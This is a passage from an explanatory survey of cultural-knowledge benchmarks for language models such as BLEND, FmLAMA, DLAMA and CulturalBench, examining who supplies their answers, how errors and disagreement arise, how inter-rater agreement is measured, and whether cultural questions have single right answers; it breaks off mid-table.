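Here p is the share of triples with a particular answer. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied. For example, if the answers are four equally common countries, the entropy is 2, and 2² is 4. The last two columns below apply this calculation to *DLAMA*'s figures.

| Group | Countries in the group | Citizenship | Country of origin |
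|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | 22 | 14 | 9 |
| East and Southeast Asia | 13 | 3 | 1.4 |
| South America | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Western (in the pair with the Arab League) | 21 | 5 | 2.5 |

The Asian and Western halves each have 1,000 triples about country of origin. In the Asian half, most of these triples have Japan as a correct answer, and the answers are no more varied than if they were split evenly among 1.4 countries. A model's score on the Asian triples therefore measures very little of what it knows about Myanmar or Mongolia.

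A builder could set a quota for every country, as BLEND does, but similar gaps would remain inside each country. Balancing by citizenship does not bring in people from villages if hardly any recorded birthplaces are rural. It also does not change who wrote the facts, and *DLAMA* warns that triples about regions in conflict may reflect the views of the people who added them.

### Who answers for a country

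Community-sourced tests can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide how many questions each country gets. They still have to find people to answer the questions. The crowdsourcing platform Prolific could not supply suitable annotators for eight of BLEND's 16 places: Algeria, South Korea, North Korea, Azerbaijan, West Java, Assam, Northern Nigeria and Ethiopia.

Prolific's rules explain much of this. In spring 2026, the platform accepted participants living in 36 countries, nearly all of them members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The list included no African countries, and it also left out China, India, Indonesia and Iran. It may have been different when BLEND's annotators took part. People from an unsupported country can join if they live in a supported one, so researchers could recruit Chinese, Indonesian and Iranian annotators who have moved abroad.

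BLEND's records suggest that this happened. Myung and colleagues report how much of their lives the annotators had spent in the country they described.

| Country | Annotators | Had lived there all their lives | Under 30 | Master's degree or doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 86 | 86% | 50% | 34% |
| Spain | 91 | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 119 | 76% | 13% | 16% |
| Mexico | 86 | 76% | 59% | 14% |
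| United States | 87 | 55% | 37% | 18% |
| Iran | 50 | 8% | 48% | 52% |
| Indonesia | 40 | 5% | 45% | 48% |
| China | 59 | 2% | 64% | 54% |

Only one of the 59 people who answered for China had always lived there, and more than half had a postgraduate degree. All of them had spent at least half their lives in China and may know it well, but they may remember the school meals of their childhood better than they know what offices offer staff today. Their habits may also differ from those of people who never went to university or never left the country. A model's answer that differs from the key for China may therefore be true of parts of Chinese life that these annotators do not know.

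Where the team recruited directly, five people answered for each place. All five annotators for Assam were women and all five for Ethiopia were men, and four of the five in each group had a master's degree. All the annotators for Azerbaijan and West Java were under 30. Some imbalance is inevitable with only five people, but it can affect the answers on topics such as family life and sport. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators sometimes came from the same locality, so an answer key labelled "Ethiopia" may partly describe one town.

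North Korea was the hardest place to represent. Three of its five annotators had spent less than half their lives there, and none was under 40. For every other place, the paper had at least one author who was a native speaker from there and could inspect the data. For North Korea, the team relied on a South Korean researcher who studies the North's language. The answers are still valuable because few other sources exist, but some may be many years out of date.

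The language experts who prepared the questions were also a narrow group. Most were academics who spoke English well, because the team used English for communication and translation. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may not represent their countries.

### Crowd platforms and forums

Other crowd platforms draw their workers from a different mix of countries. In *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018) surveyed workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, then one of the two largest platforms for small online tasks. They collected 18,000 responses in late 2016 and mid-2017. The results are old, but few other surveys have compared workers country by country.

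In all ten countries, most workers were between 18 and 34, and at least 30 per cent had a bachelor's degree or higher. Workers in the poorer countries were especially well educated, most of all in India and the Philippines. Men made up more than 60 per cent of workers in most countries, and women were the majority only in the United States and the Philippines. A cultural test that relied on such workers would mostly record what young, educated people do, who are probably less typical of the population in a poor country than in a rich one.

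Pay and payment methods also affect who takes part. Venezuela was the most active country on CrowdFlower when the survey began, and its workers reported by far the lowest household incomes of the ten countries. On Amazon's rival platform, Mechanical Turk, over 80 per cent of workers came from the United States and India. Posch and colleagues think this is probably because Amazon paid workers elsewhere only in gift cards.

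Quality checks can also skew the sample. The survey was in English in every country and included four attention checks to catch people who clicked at random or whose English was too weak. Of 1,800 responses from each country, 1,497 from the United States passed but only 877 from Indonesia. The checks were reasonable, but they probably removed some Indonesians who knew their culture well. Asking in the local language, as in BLEND, avoids this loss.

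Forum data are harder to assess. CultureBank does not record who its commenters are, so one can calculate a representation ratio for the groups they discuss but not for the commenters themselves. A demographic profile of all Reddit or TikTok users would not solve this, because those who post under "#cultureshock" are a small and unusual part of the audience. They have probably travelled or moved abroad, and they wrote the comments in CultureBank in English. People who have never been abroad have little reason to post there. Myung and colleagues similarly object that such datasets are usually in a single language and that social media do not fully capture everyday behaviour.

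### Choosing what to record and choosing whom to ask

In Wikidata, the skew comes from thousands of separate decisions, and nobody chose Norway's 3.39 per cent share of the citizenship statements. According to Ripoll and colleagues, few editors work across the whole site. Most stay with a few subjects that interest them and tend to edit in their own language. They also seldom know how other people will use the data, so an editor who adds Norwegian skiers has no reason to think about the balance of a test for language models. The site's templates for describing items also reflect these interests. There is one for Swedish footballers and one for Chilean women footballers, but none for players from other countries.

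A few researchers choose the countries for a community-sourced test in advance, and anyone can see which ones they chose. Countries they leave out aren't represented at all. BLEND covers 16 places that are home to roughly a third of the world's people, and everyone else has a representation ratio of zero. Wikidata has at least some information about countries such as Chad and Laos, though it may have little. SCALE shows this difference within one project, because it searched Wikidata for 29 countries but asked people in only nine.

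The two methods' biases are also visible in different places. Anyone can count Wikidata's statements by country, but its editors need not reveal their nationality, age or education, so it is difficult to tell whether Ethiopians wrote the entries on Ethiopia. BLEND publishes these details about its annotators. Its content looks perfectly balanced, so its skew is visible only in the tables describing them.

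The remedies differ too. Researchers can add a country to a questionnaire by recruiting five people, as Ousidhoum and colleagues did to extend BLEND. Adding facts to Wikidata requires editors, and usually published sources. Kronk recommends campaigns to write about people from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and to add descriptions and alternative names in languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. Software can do some of this work if a suitable list already exists. Shaik and colleagues used a program to match a catalogue of 112 Black scientists to Wikidata items. The program ranked the right person first in 93.75 per cent of cases, which would let a bot fill in missing details and create items for scientists Wikidata lacked. But a bot needs a catalogue to copy, so someone would first have to ask families in rural Ethiopia what they eat on a weekday before a bot could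 add those facts.

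## How errors, omissions and disagreement arise in each source

An answer key can go wrong in four ways. It can contain a false answer, lack a valid one, give an answer too general or too specific to compare fairly with a model's reply, or record one answer where members of the culture differ. Each fault makes a scoring program mark some good replies wrong or some bad ones right, but the faults have different causes and remedies.

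| Fault | Example from Wikidata | Example from BLEND |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Spain as the origin of bouillabaisse (an invented edit) | "English" as a language other than English that Iranian schools teach |
| Missing answer | Soy sauce chicken with chicken as its only ingredient | A street food that none of the five annotators thought of |
| Wrong level of detail | "Oil" for a recipe that needs sesame oil | "Benefits" as the most important perk for American employees |
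| Real disagreement | Rogan josh as an Iranian dish, although many people associate it with Kashmir | Vacation and healthcare, with three votes each, as that perk |

Myung and colleagues include the Iranian answer among their published examples. One annotator answered "English", and this stayed in the key even though reviewers were supposed to remove invalid answers.

### What Wikidata's checks can catch

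Wikidata editors can attach rules, called constraints, to a property. For example, a person should normally have only one date of birth, and a country of origin should be a place. Software lists items that break these rules for people to review. It would flag saffron as bouillabaisse's country of origin, but it would miss the error if someone entered Spain, because Spain is a place. A rule can also require one property to accompany another, which exposes some omissions, but no general rule can detect that soy sauce is missing from the ingredients of soy sauce chicken.

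Vandalism control on Wikidata depends on somebody noticing a bad edit. Wikidata saves every version of an item, so an editor can easily restore an earlier one. Volunteers review recent changes, software flags edits that resemble past vandalism, and administrators can block accounts or restrict who may edit a popular item.

These measures work best on items that many people watch. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, report that just over 24,000 active users and 300 automated programs maintained more than 80 million entries in December 2020, or roughly 3,300 entries for each active user. A plausible but wrong ingredient in the entry for a village dish could stay for years, while a rude word in the entry for France will probably disappear within minutes.

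A test also keeps whatever Wikidata contained on the day its builders copied the data. If an editor later removes a false statement from Wikidata, the statement remains in the test's answer key.

### How well references support Wikidata's facts

References are Wikidata's main defence against false statements. Wikidata allows conflicting claims to stand side by side, so editors tend to argue about the quality of sources rather than which claim is true. Under its guidelines, nearly every claim should have a reference, except for common knowledge (the sun is a star), facts that can be checked in the subject itself (a book's author) and identifiers that anyone can look up. Amaral and colleagues note that the constraint checks do not take references into account and that the guidelines are enforced inconsistently.

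In a random fifth of Wikidata, almost 196 million claims, 77 per cent of claims had at least one reference. This figure is now about five years old, and it is a poor guide to cultural facts because science dominates the references. Nearly 38 per cent of the web links led to a single biology site, and one reference to an astronomical catalogue supported more than 1.5 million claims. The share of claims with references could be very different for dishes or festivals.

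Some references also give little assurance that a claim is correct. One was used for over 700,000 claims but recorded only that the data came from the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. A computer program wrote most of that edition.

The team sampled 385 references in each of six languages to judge their quality. Where a website offered machine-readable data, a program checked whether the data matched the claim. For the other references, five crowd workers looked at each page and reported whether it stated the subject, property and object of the triple. About 92 per cent of references supported their claim, ranging from 87 per cent in Dutch to 95 per cent in Swedish.

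The languages differed far more in how many of their references were authoritative, meaning that the author and publisher met Wikipedia's rules for reliable sources. The Swedish figure below is calculated from the overall average of 67 per cent.

| Language of the reference | Authoritative | Where many of the references lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 95% | Museums, art institutes and heritage centres |
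| English | 91% | Biology databases and scientific publications |
| Portuguese | 66% | Wikipedia and an international library file of names |
| Spanish | 55% | Wikipedia |
| Japanese | 52% | Wikipedia and the same library file |
| Swedish | about 43% | A Wikimedia archive of monuments and the National Library |

The Dutch references are the most relevant to culture, but museums and heritage centres document paintings and buildings better than everyday meals. In Japanese, 41 per cent of the references led to Wikipedia, so checking one of those facts against the Wikipedia article would only compare it with its own source.

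Links to Wikipedia supported their claims in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for direct links to other websites. References that named a source, such as a database, without leading to the page with the claim supported it in only 26 per cent of cases. An editor who wants a reference that readers can easily check may therefore choose one that does not count as authoritative.

A claim can be true even if its reference fails this test, because the page may have moved or closed. When the team tried a sample of 18,000 web links, 92 per cent still worked, but three of the five most widely shared links gave errors. A good reference doesn't prevent omissions either. An entry for soy sauce chicken can cite a cookbook to show that the dish contains chicken and still leave out soy sauce.

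### Ingredients that Wikidata leaves out

FmLAMA, the cooking test built from Wikidata, shows how much missing and badly worded answers can affect scores. Zhou and colleagues first scored models by exact match, so an ingredient counted only if it appeared in Wikidata's list under the same name. They then had people re-score the replies of Llama 3, the highest-scoring model.

For each of 14 countries, the team recruited three raters on Prolific who knew the cuisine. The raters accepted substitutes and traditional ingredients as well as the ingredients on Wikidata's list. They could look up recipes online, but the team instructed them not to ask an AI model.

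In an example from the rating website, Wikidata listed peanuts, Sichuan pepper, Shaoxing wine and chicken meat as ingredients of kung pao chicken. The model's top four guesses were chicken, chilli, meat and shrimp, none of which exactly matches the list. In the example, chicken counts as a substitute for "chicken meat" and chilli counts as a traditional ingredient that Wikidata lacks, while meat is marked "maybe" and shrimp is rejected. The model therefore gets two out of four instead of the zero it would get from exact matching.

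Llama 3's score rose in all 14 countries, but by very different amounts. The table shows scores out of 100 for seven of them. The last column gives a measure of agreement among the raters, explained below.

| Country | Dishes | Exact match | Rank | Human score | Rank | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 21 | 45.7 | 1 | 51.7 | 12 | 0.61 |
| India | 132 | 37.6 | 2 | 63.7 | 4 | 0.58 |
| United States | 285 | 36.6 | 3 | 70.3 | 2 | 0.48 |
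| United Kingdom | 83 | 32.2 | 4 | 72.3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Greece | 21 | 31.6 | 5 | 51.2 | 13 | 0.35 |
| China | 97 | 30.4 | 6 | 69.0 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Russia | 27 | 11.8 | 14 | 44.9 | 14 | 0.51 |

Iran fell from first place to twelfth. One possible reason is that Wikidata's lists had made Llama 3's knowledge of Iranian food seem greater than it was, but there are several others.

One reason exact match and the human score can disagree is that they measure different things. Exact match covers the model's whole ranking and gives partial credit for a correct ingredient lower down. The human score covers only the top guesses, up to the number of ingredients Wikidata lists for the dish. For albaloo polo, an Iranian dish of rice with sour cherries, Llama 3 ranked rice second. If Wikidata listed only rice, exact match would give half a point. The human score would depend only on the model's first guess,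 and would be zero if the raters rejected it.

The raters also differed from country to country. Three lenient raters in Britain and three strict ones in Iran would produce a gap in scores even if the model knew both cuisines equally well. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues give no overall human score.

Finally, Iran has only 21 dishes, so each is worth almost five points. Suppose that the scores of individual dishes have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard error of Iran's average is then

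35 / √21 ≈ 8 points

This is about as large as Iran's lead over India under exact match. The ranks in the human scoring are also uncertain, since less than two points separate Turkey in ninth place from Iran in twelfth. With so few dishes, odd cases can also noticeably affect a country's score. At least two of Iran's dishes, pomegranate soup and eggplant caviar, have an ingredient in their English name, and Llama 3 ranked that ingredient first for both dishes.

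Exact match seems to have understated what the model knew, probably by more for some countries than for others. A ranking of countries by exact match may therefore partly reflect how fully editors have described each cuisine.

Human scoring corrected two of the four faults, missing answers and wrong levels of detail. It did not correct false answers, because the raters saw Wikidata's list and had instructions to accept anything on it. If an editor had listed coffee as an ingredient of mapo tofu, the raters, too, would have given a point to a model that answered coffee.

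The team also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a rater. Its scores for the 14 countries had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but it gave Russia 31 points where people gave 45, and Spain 43 where people gave 53. Replacing people with the model would have lowered the scores for these two countries while leaving the United States almost unchanged.

### What kappa measures

Raters can agree by luck. If two people each accept nine ingredients out of ten at random, they will still give the same verdict 82 per cent of the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

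κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which Zhou and colleagues used, handles more than two raters by averaging over all pairs.

Suppose that pairs of raters agree on 80 per cent of ingredients, and that 60 per cent of all verdicts are "correct" and 40 per cent "incorrect". The agreement expected by chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so

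κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Agreement between raters averaged 0.57 across FmLAMA's 14 countries. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are substantial. Turkey's raters agreed most, at 0.78, and Greece's least, at 0.35. The United Kingdom ranked first in the human scoring, based on the ratings of three people who agreed only moderately.

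Kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. If two raters each mark 95 per cent of ingredients "correct", their expected agreement by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their kappa is about −0.05, which looks as if they agree no more than chance would predict. One alternative, Randolph's kappa, calculates chance agreement as if verdicts were spread evenly over the categories. With two categories, chance agreement (Pₑ) is 0.5, and the same raters score 0.8.

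Amaral and colleagues asked crowd workers what had prevented them from finding a claim on a web page. For Japanese references, agreement among the workers was −0.09 by Fleiss' kappa but 0.79 by Randolph's. Anyone comparing the reliability of two cultural tests therefore needs to know which kappa each one reports and how lopsided the verdicts were.

Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, because they may share a misconception or, as with FmLAMA, have been shown the same suggested answer.

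### How far BLEND's annotators agree

BLEND has no kappa because its annotators wrote their own answers rather than choosing from fixed categories. Myung and colleagues instead counted votes for the most popular answer. These averaged 3.16 out of five overall, ranging from 2.78 in Northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea.

An average of 3.16 votes for the most popular answer can overstate agreement, because that answer gets at least one vote even if nobody agrees, and usually more by luck. If a population is evenly split among five breakfast foods and five random people each name the food they eat, the most popular answer will get 2.29 votes on average, although only a fifth of the population eats each food. BLEND's annotators could also give up to three answers each, which makes overlap more likely.

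Annotators replied "I don't know" an average of 1.01 times per question. The average was 0.42 in South Korea and 1.91 in Northern Nigeria. Questions about sport and about holidays and leisure had the highest rates, which Myung and colleagues think is because some sports and holidays are not well known everywhere.

These replies change the meaning of the vote counts. In the eight places with only five annotators, there may often have been nobody to replace a person who did not know. If so, only about 3.1 people answered the average question about Northern Nigeria, and 2.78 of them gave the most popular answer:

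2.78 / (5 − 1.91) ≈ 90 per cent

The same calculation for South Korea gives 3.50 / (5 − 0.42), or about 76 per cent. On this measure, Northern Nigeria moves from the lowest agreement among these eight places to the highest. The calculation is rough because it divides one average by another, but it suggests that annotators in Northern Nigeria often did not know an answer and seldom contradicted each other, so the low vote count there is not a sign of a divided culture.

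Annotators can also give answers that are too vague. One American named "benefits" as the most important perk, which made it an acceptable answer, so a model can earn a point for an answer that conveys almost no information. An answer key can be too specific as well. Ousidhoum and colleagues had annotators list other names for the same thing, such as "duren" and "buah duren" for durian, so that a model would not lose a point for its choice of word.

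Myung and colleagues deliberately did not accept answers in BLEND merely because they were close in meaning. A program that compares meanings might accept "cake" or "bread" when the correct answer is "croissant". Exact matching avoids this mistake, but Myung and colleagues acknowledge that BLEND marks some correct answers wrong because nobody can foresee every wording.

### What five annotators can and cannot show

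Even if every annotator is honest and well informed, five people are a small sample. Suppose that a share p of the population follows a certain practice, that the annotators are a random sample, and that each one names the practice if they follow it. The chance that exactly k of the five name it is

C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. For a practice that 60 per cent of people share, the chance that a majority of the annotators name it is the sum for three, four and five people:

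0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68 per cent

A practice that most people follow would therefore fail to get a majority in almost one case in three. The table gives the results for other shares.

| Share of the population | At least three of five name it | Nobody names it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 68% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 8% |
| 20% | 6% | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 59% |

The middle column applies to rules that require agreement. Under a stricter rule, such as CulturalBench's four votes out of five, the practice that 60 per cent share would have only about a one-in-three chance of being kept. The last column applies to BLEND's short-answer version, where one vote makes an answer acceptable. A custom that a fifth of the country follows, possibly tens of millions of people, would still be missing from the key one time in three.

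Adding annotators makes a majority vote more reliable, but only gradually. With 25 annotators instead of five, a practice that 60 per cent of people share would get a majority about 85 per cent of the time.

Real annotators depart from these assumptions in both directions. People often name what they consider typical of their country even if they don't do it themselves, which makes well-known customs more likely to appear. But five people from one town are not independent. If everyone in a town had the same habits, asking five residents would give a researcher no more information than asking one. For a practice that 60 per cent of people share, the chance that a majority of the five name it would then fall from 68 to 60 per cent, and the chance that nobody names it would rise from 1 to 40 per cent.

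Adding questions does not reduce the error in the eight places where the same five recruits answered all of them.

### Telling mistakes from real differences

Unlike vote counts, annotators' reasons can show why a minority answered differently. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well models respond to Arabic users, had several people rate each reply from 1 to 5 and explain their ratings. The researchers then examined the 50 replies whose ratings differed most.

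In one case, a user asked at what age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend, and annotators rated the model's reply 1, 1 and 5. The researchers classed this as an annotator's error because one rating did not fit its explanation. Only a few of the 50 cases were like this. The researchers also checked how long annotators spent on each reply and found no times short enough to suggest careless clicking.

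These were ratings of replies, but the method would also work for an answer key. BLEND's annotators gave short answers without explanations. If one of them says that children in a country eat rice as a snack, nobody can tell whether that person misread the question or grew up in a family that did so. Whether a family difference like this should count as an error is a separate question.

### Audits of finished tests

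Researchers have begun to re-examine cultural tests after publication. In the largest of these audits, *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026), two language models each scored every question in 14 Arabic datasets, three of them on culture, against ten criteria. If either model gave a question fewer than seven points, or if the two disagreed strongly, native speakers reviewed it and decided whether to keep it.

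| Test | Questions | Discarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| ArabCulture | 3,482 | 7 | 0.2% |
| PalmX (culture and Islamic studies) | 3,001 | 25 | 0.8% |
| ArabicMMLU (school examinations) | 14,163 | 436 | 3.1% |

Many of the faults were clerical. Some questions in PalmX had an empty answer field or a correct answer that was not among the options, and some in ArabicMMLU had no correct option. In ArabCulture, the main complaint was that questions treated stereotypes as facts, for example by attributing one kind of behaviour to a whole nation or to all its women. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) similarly objects to BLEND, arguing that questions without an objective answer tend toward stereotyped views.

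The low shares for the cultural tests are minimums, because people checked a question only if a model had flagged it. A model can flag an empty field, but it will not flag a false statement about Omani weddings if it treats the statement as true or lacks information about the subject. If the models flagged only a tenth of the false answers in ArabCulture, the true number would be ten times what the audit found.

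*IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, used a similar procedure before its release. The team ran models on a draft and flagged questions with suspicious results, such as two AI judges giving very different marks to the same reply. Experts reviewed the 462 flagged questions and corrected 112, or 3.2 per cent of the whole test. They revised the reference answer in 78 cases and reworded the question in 82, so many needed both. About three quarters of the flags were false alarms, and again nobody knows how many errors were not flagged.

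Experts can also read every item. AlQadi and colleagues describe ILMAAM, a 2025 project in which eleven experts annotated more than 2,500 Arabic questions to filter out those that did not fit the culture. Estimating the error rate from a large enough random sample takes less work. If people from the culture review 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is very likely below 1 per cent.

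None of these audits put BLEND's questions to a new group of people. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which adapts BLEND to test models that interpret images, came closest to re-examining it. Its annotators flagged 39 question templates, but they objected to the new wording, not the original answers. Repeating the survey with five different people per country would show how much the answer key depends on who answered. If the most popular answer changed for a third of the questions, a model's score on those questions would mean little.

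### Correcting a live database and a frozen file

Anyone who notices that Wikidata's entry for kung pao chicken omits chilli can add it in a minute, and the next query will return it. Editing most items requires no permission or account, although editors should cite a source. This openness also lets in new errors, so a correct entry may later become wrong.

A test made from Wikidata does not receive these corrections. CUBE and SCALE, for example, use copies from 2024. Their builders could run the queries again, but a new copy would bring in thousands of unrelated changes along with the corrections, so scores from before and after would no longer be comparable. If a program instead queries Wikidata each time it scores a model, the same replies could get different scores at different times.

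Answers from people are harder to correct because there is usually no source to look up. To decide whether an odd answer about school meals in Assam is a mistake, someone has to find people from Assam and ask. Practices also change, so an answer about the most popular lunch or the usual time to leave work may have been right when the annotators gave it but out of date a few years later, with nothing in the file to show it.

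Myung and colleagues promised to keep BLEND's code up to date and resolve problems, and they invite contributions. The data's licence also lets others publish a corrected version, as long as they credit the original and use the same licence. However, several slightly different tests can then circulate under one name.

A public file also becomes less useful as a test as models learn from it. When Ousidhoum and colleagues organised a competition with the extended BLEND, they based the main results on the newly added countries and regions because some companies might have trained their models on the original questions, which had been public since 2024. Correcting the old answers would not solve this, since a model that has seen a question may have learned the old answer, the new one or both.

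As a practical compromise, test builders can release dated versions, leave each one unchanged, list every correction in the next and save the replies of the models they have tested. If they then score the old replies against the new answer key, any change in the result must come from the corrections.

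## Whether a cultural question has one right answer

Careful checking can remove mistakes from an answer key, but people in one country would still answer some questions differently because they live differently. Critics of cultural tests conclude that many of these questions have no single right answer. Their argument has four steps:

1. A question with one correct answer assumes a population that shares the answer.
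2. Tests usually take a country as the population, and countries contain groups with different practices.
3. The answer key therefore contains either what most people do or what somebody has documented.
4. A model can then lose a mark for a true answer about a minority.

A question about a novelist's year of birth has one answer whatever people in the country do, so the argument mainly concerns questions about practices. Researchers can test whether a population shares an answer to these. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: the question may be hard for everybody, individual annotators may differ systematically, or the same groups of annotators may consistently agree with each other. A larger panel would not remove the third kind of disagreement, for example if northerners always give one answer and southerners another.

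### How much one country can vary

India provides the most direct evidence of differences within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions the same 611 questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an answer to a question if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and the answer was the same in every region for 52 of these, or 39.4 per cent.

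Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is mostly regional, but their matching rule was strict. They counted it as a disagreement when one region answered "silk" and another "silk and cotton" to a question about which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations. Any two regions also agreed on most of the questions that both could answer (60 to 68 per cent).

Some regional differences are clear under any rule. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named jallikattu, in which participants try to hold on to a bull, while people in Central India named kite flying. Shops offer discounts around Durga Puja in the East and around Diwali in the North. Only two of the 109 questions on festivals and rituals got the same answer from all five regions.

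Agreement among annotators can also depend on how well they know a place. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged situations in their own country, possibly because familiar norms seem more negotiable. High agreement may therefore mean that people in a culture share a norm, or that the annotators don't know the culture well.

### A shared dish, a religious holiday and a local custom

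Chak-chak is a cake made in Russia's Tatar and Bashkir communities and across Central Asia. It is older than the modern borders, so a question about its country of origin has several true answers. Zhou and colleagues dropped dishes with more than one origin from FmLAMA "to maintain cultural specificity". But FmLAMA's questions are about ingredients, and they can be answered without deciding where a dish comes from. Dropping shared dishes mainly makes it easier to report scores by country, and counting each one under all of its countries would also have made this easier.

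Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, kept such dishes. They collected 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian, and had annotators research the origins and list every relevant country. A fifth of the Russian-language dishes and 27 per cent of the Ukrainian-language ones had more than one. The score for each dish compares the countries that the model names with those in the key:

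score = countries in both lists / countries in either list

The answer key for chak-chak lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. A model that answers "Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan" gets 2/5, and one that answers "Russia" gets 1/5, although both answers are true. This scoring suits a question that asks for every country of origin. If the question asks for one country, accepting any country on the list would be fairer.

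Keeping shared dishes also revealed a bias. Of the 433 dishes with names in both Russian and Ukrainian, 35 per cent had both Russia and Ukraine among their origins. For these dishes, all of which FmLAMA's rule would have removed, models tended to name Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

The second case is a holiday that one religious group keeps. Roughly a third of Ethiopians are Muslim, and most of the others are Christian. BLEND's question about which holiday brings the whole family together could have at least two true answers there, Eid al-Fitr and Christmas. A random panel of five Ethiopians would include no Muslims about 13 per cent of the time and a Muslim majority about 21 per cent, so the top answer could depend on who was chosen.

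A question about a holiday that only one group in a country keeps can have one right answer, as long as it asks about that group and not the whole country. For example, if the question is when Ethiopian Orthodox Christians celebrate Christmas, the usual answer is 7 January, and many of their Muslim neighbours could give it too.

A local custom can disappear altogether. At festivals in Kerala, in south-west India, crews race a long snake boat called the chundan vallam. According to Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, few people even in neighbouring Tamil Nadu would know it. About one Indian in 40 lives in Kerala. If only people from Kerala named the boat race, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen Indians would do so is

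1 − (39/40)⁵ ≈ 12 per cent

CulturalBench's rule requires four of the five to name it, and the chance of that is about one in 500,000. A panel drawn only from Kerala could easily agree on it.

Wikidata can include minority customs that a national questionnaire might miss. An editor can add an Indian boat race by citing a published source, even if most Indians would not give it as an answer. But a common custom can be left out if no published source documents it. The answer keys from the two sources can therefore leave out different minorities.

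### The wider criticism

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. Limited coverage of cultures was the most common, appearing in 40 per cent of the papers. In 28 per cent, researchers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group, and in 12 per cent that their data could not capture how a culture changed.

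Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman think these admissions recur because the field lacks a theory of culture. They take one from sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people create social identities through language and other behaviour. On this view, a person can belong to several cultures at once and present themselves differently to a parent and to a classmate. There is also "no single ground truth", because any description of a culture is partial and depends on who gives it.

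The main example is cultural facts that researchers extract from online discussion. Some Americans call a fizzy drink "pop" and others call it "soda", and saying "pop" can suggest that someone comes from the Midwest. Once people notice and discuss this association, it becomes cultural knowledge itself and can outlast the habit. For example, people may still describe Pittsburgh in terms of its industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

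They argue that a collection of statements such as "In group X, people believe Y" contains stereotypes. It records what the people who post think of a group and leaves out whatever nobody finds worth discussing.

"Stereotype" has a technical meaning here, and a stereotype in this sense can be true. For example, people often say that nobody tips in Japan, and visitors who follow this advice will rarely make a mistake. The argument applies most directly to CultureBank, which consists of such remarks. It applies partly to BLEND, whose annotators may name what they consider typical, and hardly at all to a Wikidata triple about the location of a bridge. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman also accept that datasets of this kind are useful.

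AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, make a similar case from anthropology. They examined a hand-picked set of about 20 tests for six faults:

- taking material or annotators from platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- treating a few annotators as representatives of a group
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
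- assuming consensus where people disagree
- removing questions from their social and historical context

They find the first three faults in BLEND, and the first and third in CulturalBench. Surprisingly, they do not fault either test for assuming consensus, which they define as treating aggregated judgements as correct answers. BLEND's multiple-choice version and CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule both seem to do this, although BLEND's short-answer version largely avoids it.

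AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend keeping "plural ground truths", so that a dataset records where people disagree and the reasons they give. They also want communities to help decide which disagreements matter. They do not specify how to score a model against such a record.

### Keeping the question and changing the key

One reply to the critics is that factual knowledge is necessary even if it is not sufficient. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman themselves give the example of an AI agent that buys food online and must not break a customer's religious dietary laws. The agent has to know the laws and also find out whether the customer follows them. If the answer key is sound, a low score on a factual test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while a high score is weaker evidence of competence.

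Another reply is to accept more than one answer. BLEND's short-answer version already does this, counting a minority practice as correct if one of its followers on the panel named it. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), majority voting became standard because annotation platforms expected a single label for each item, even though alternatives were feasible.

An answer key can also record the share of people who gave each answer. Suppose 60 per cent of a population eats rice for breakfast, 30 per cent bread and 10 per cent porridge. Researchers ask two models the same question many times. For each model, they compare the share of its answers naming each food with the population's share and take the smaller of the two. They then add up these smaller shares to get the model's overlap with the population.

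| | Rice | Bread | Porridge | Score if only "rice" is correct | Overlap with the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
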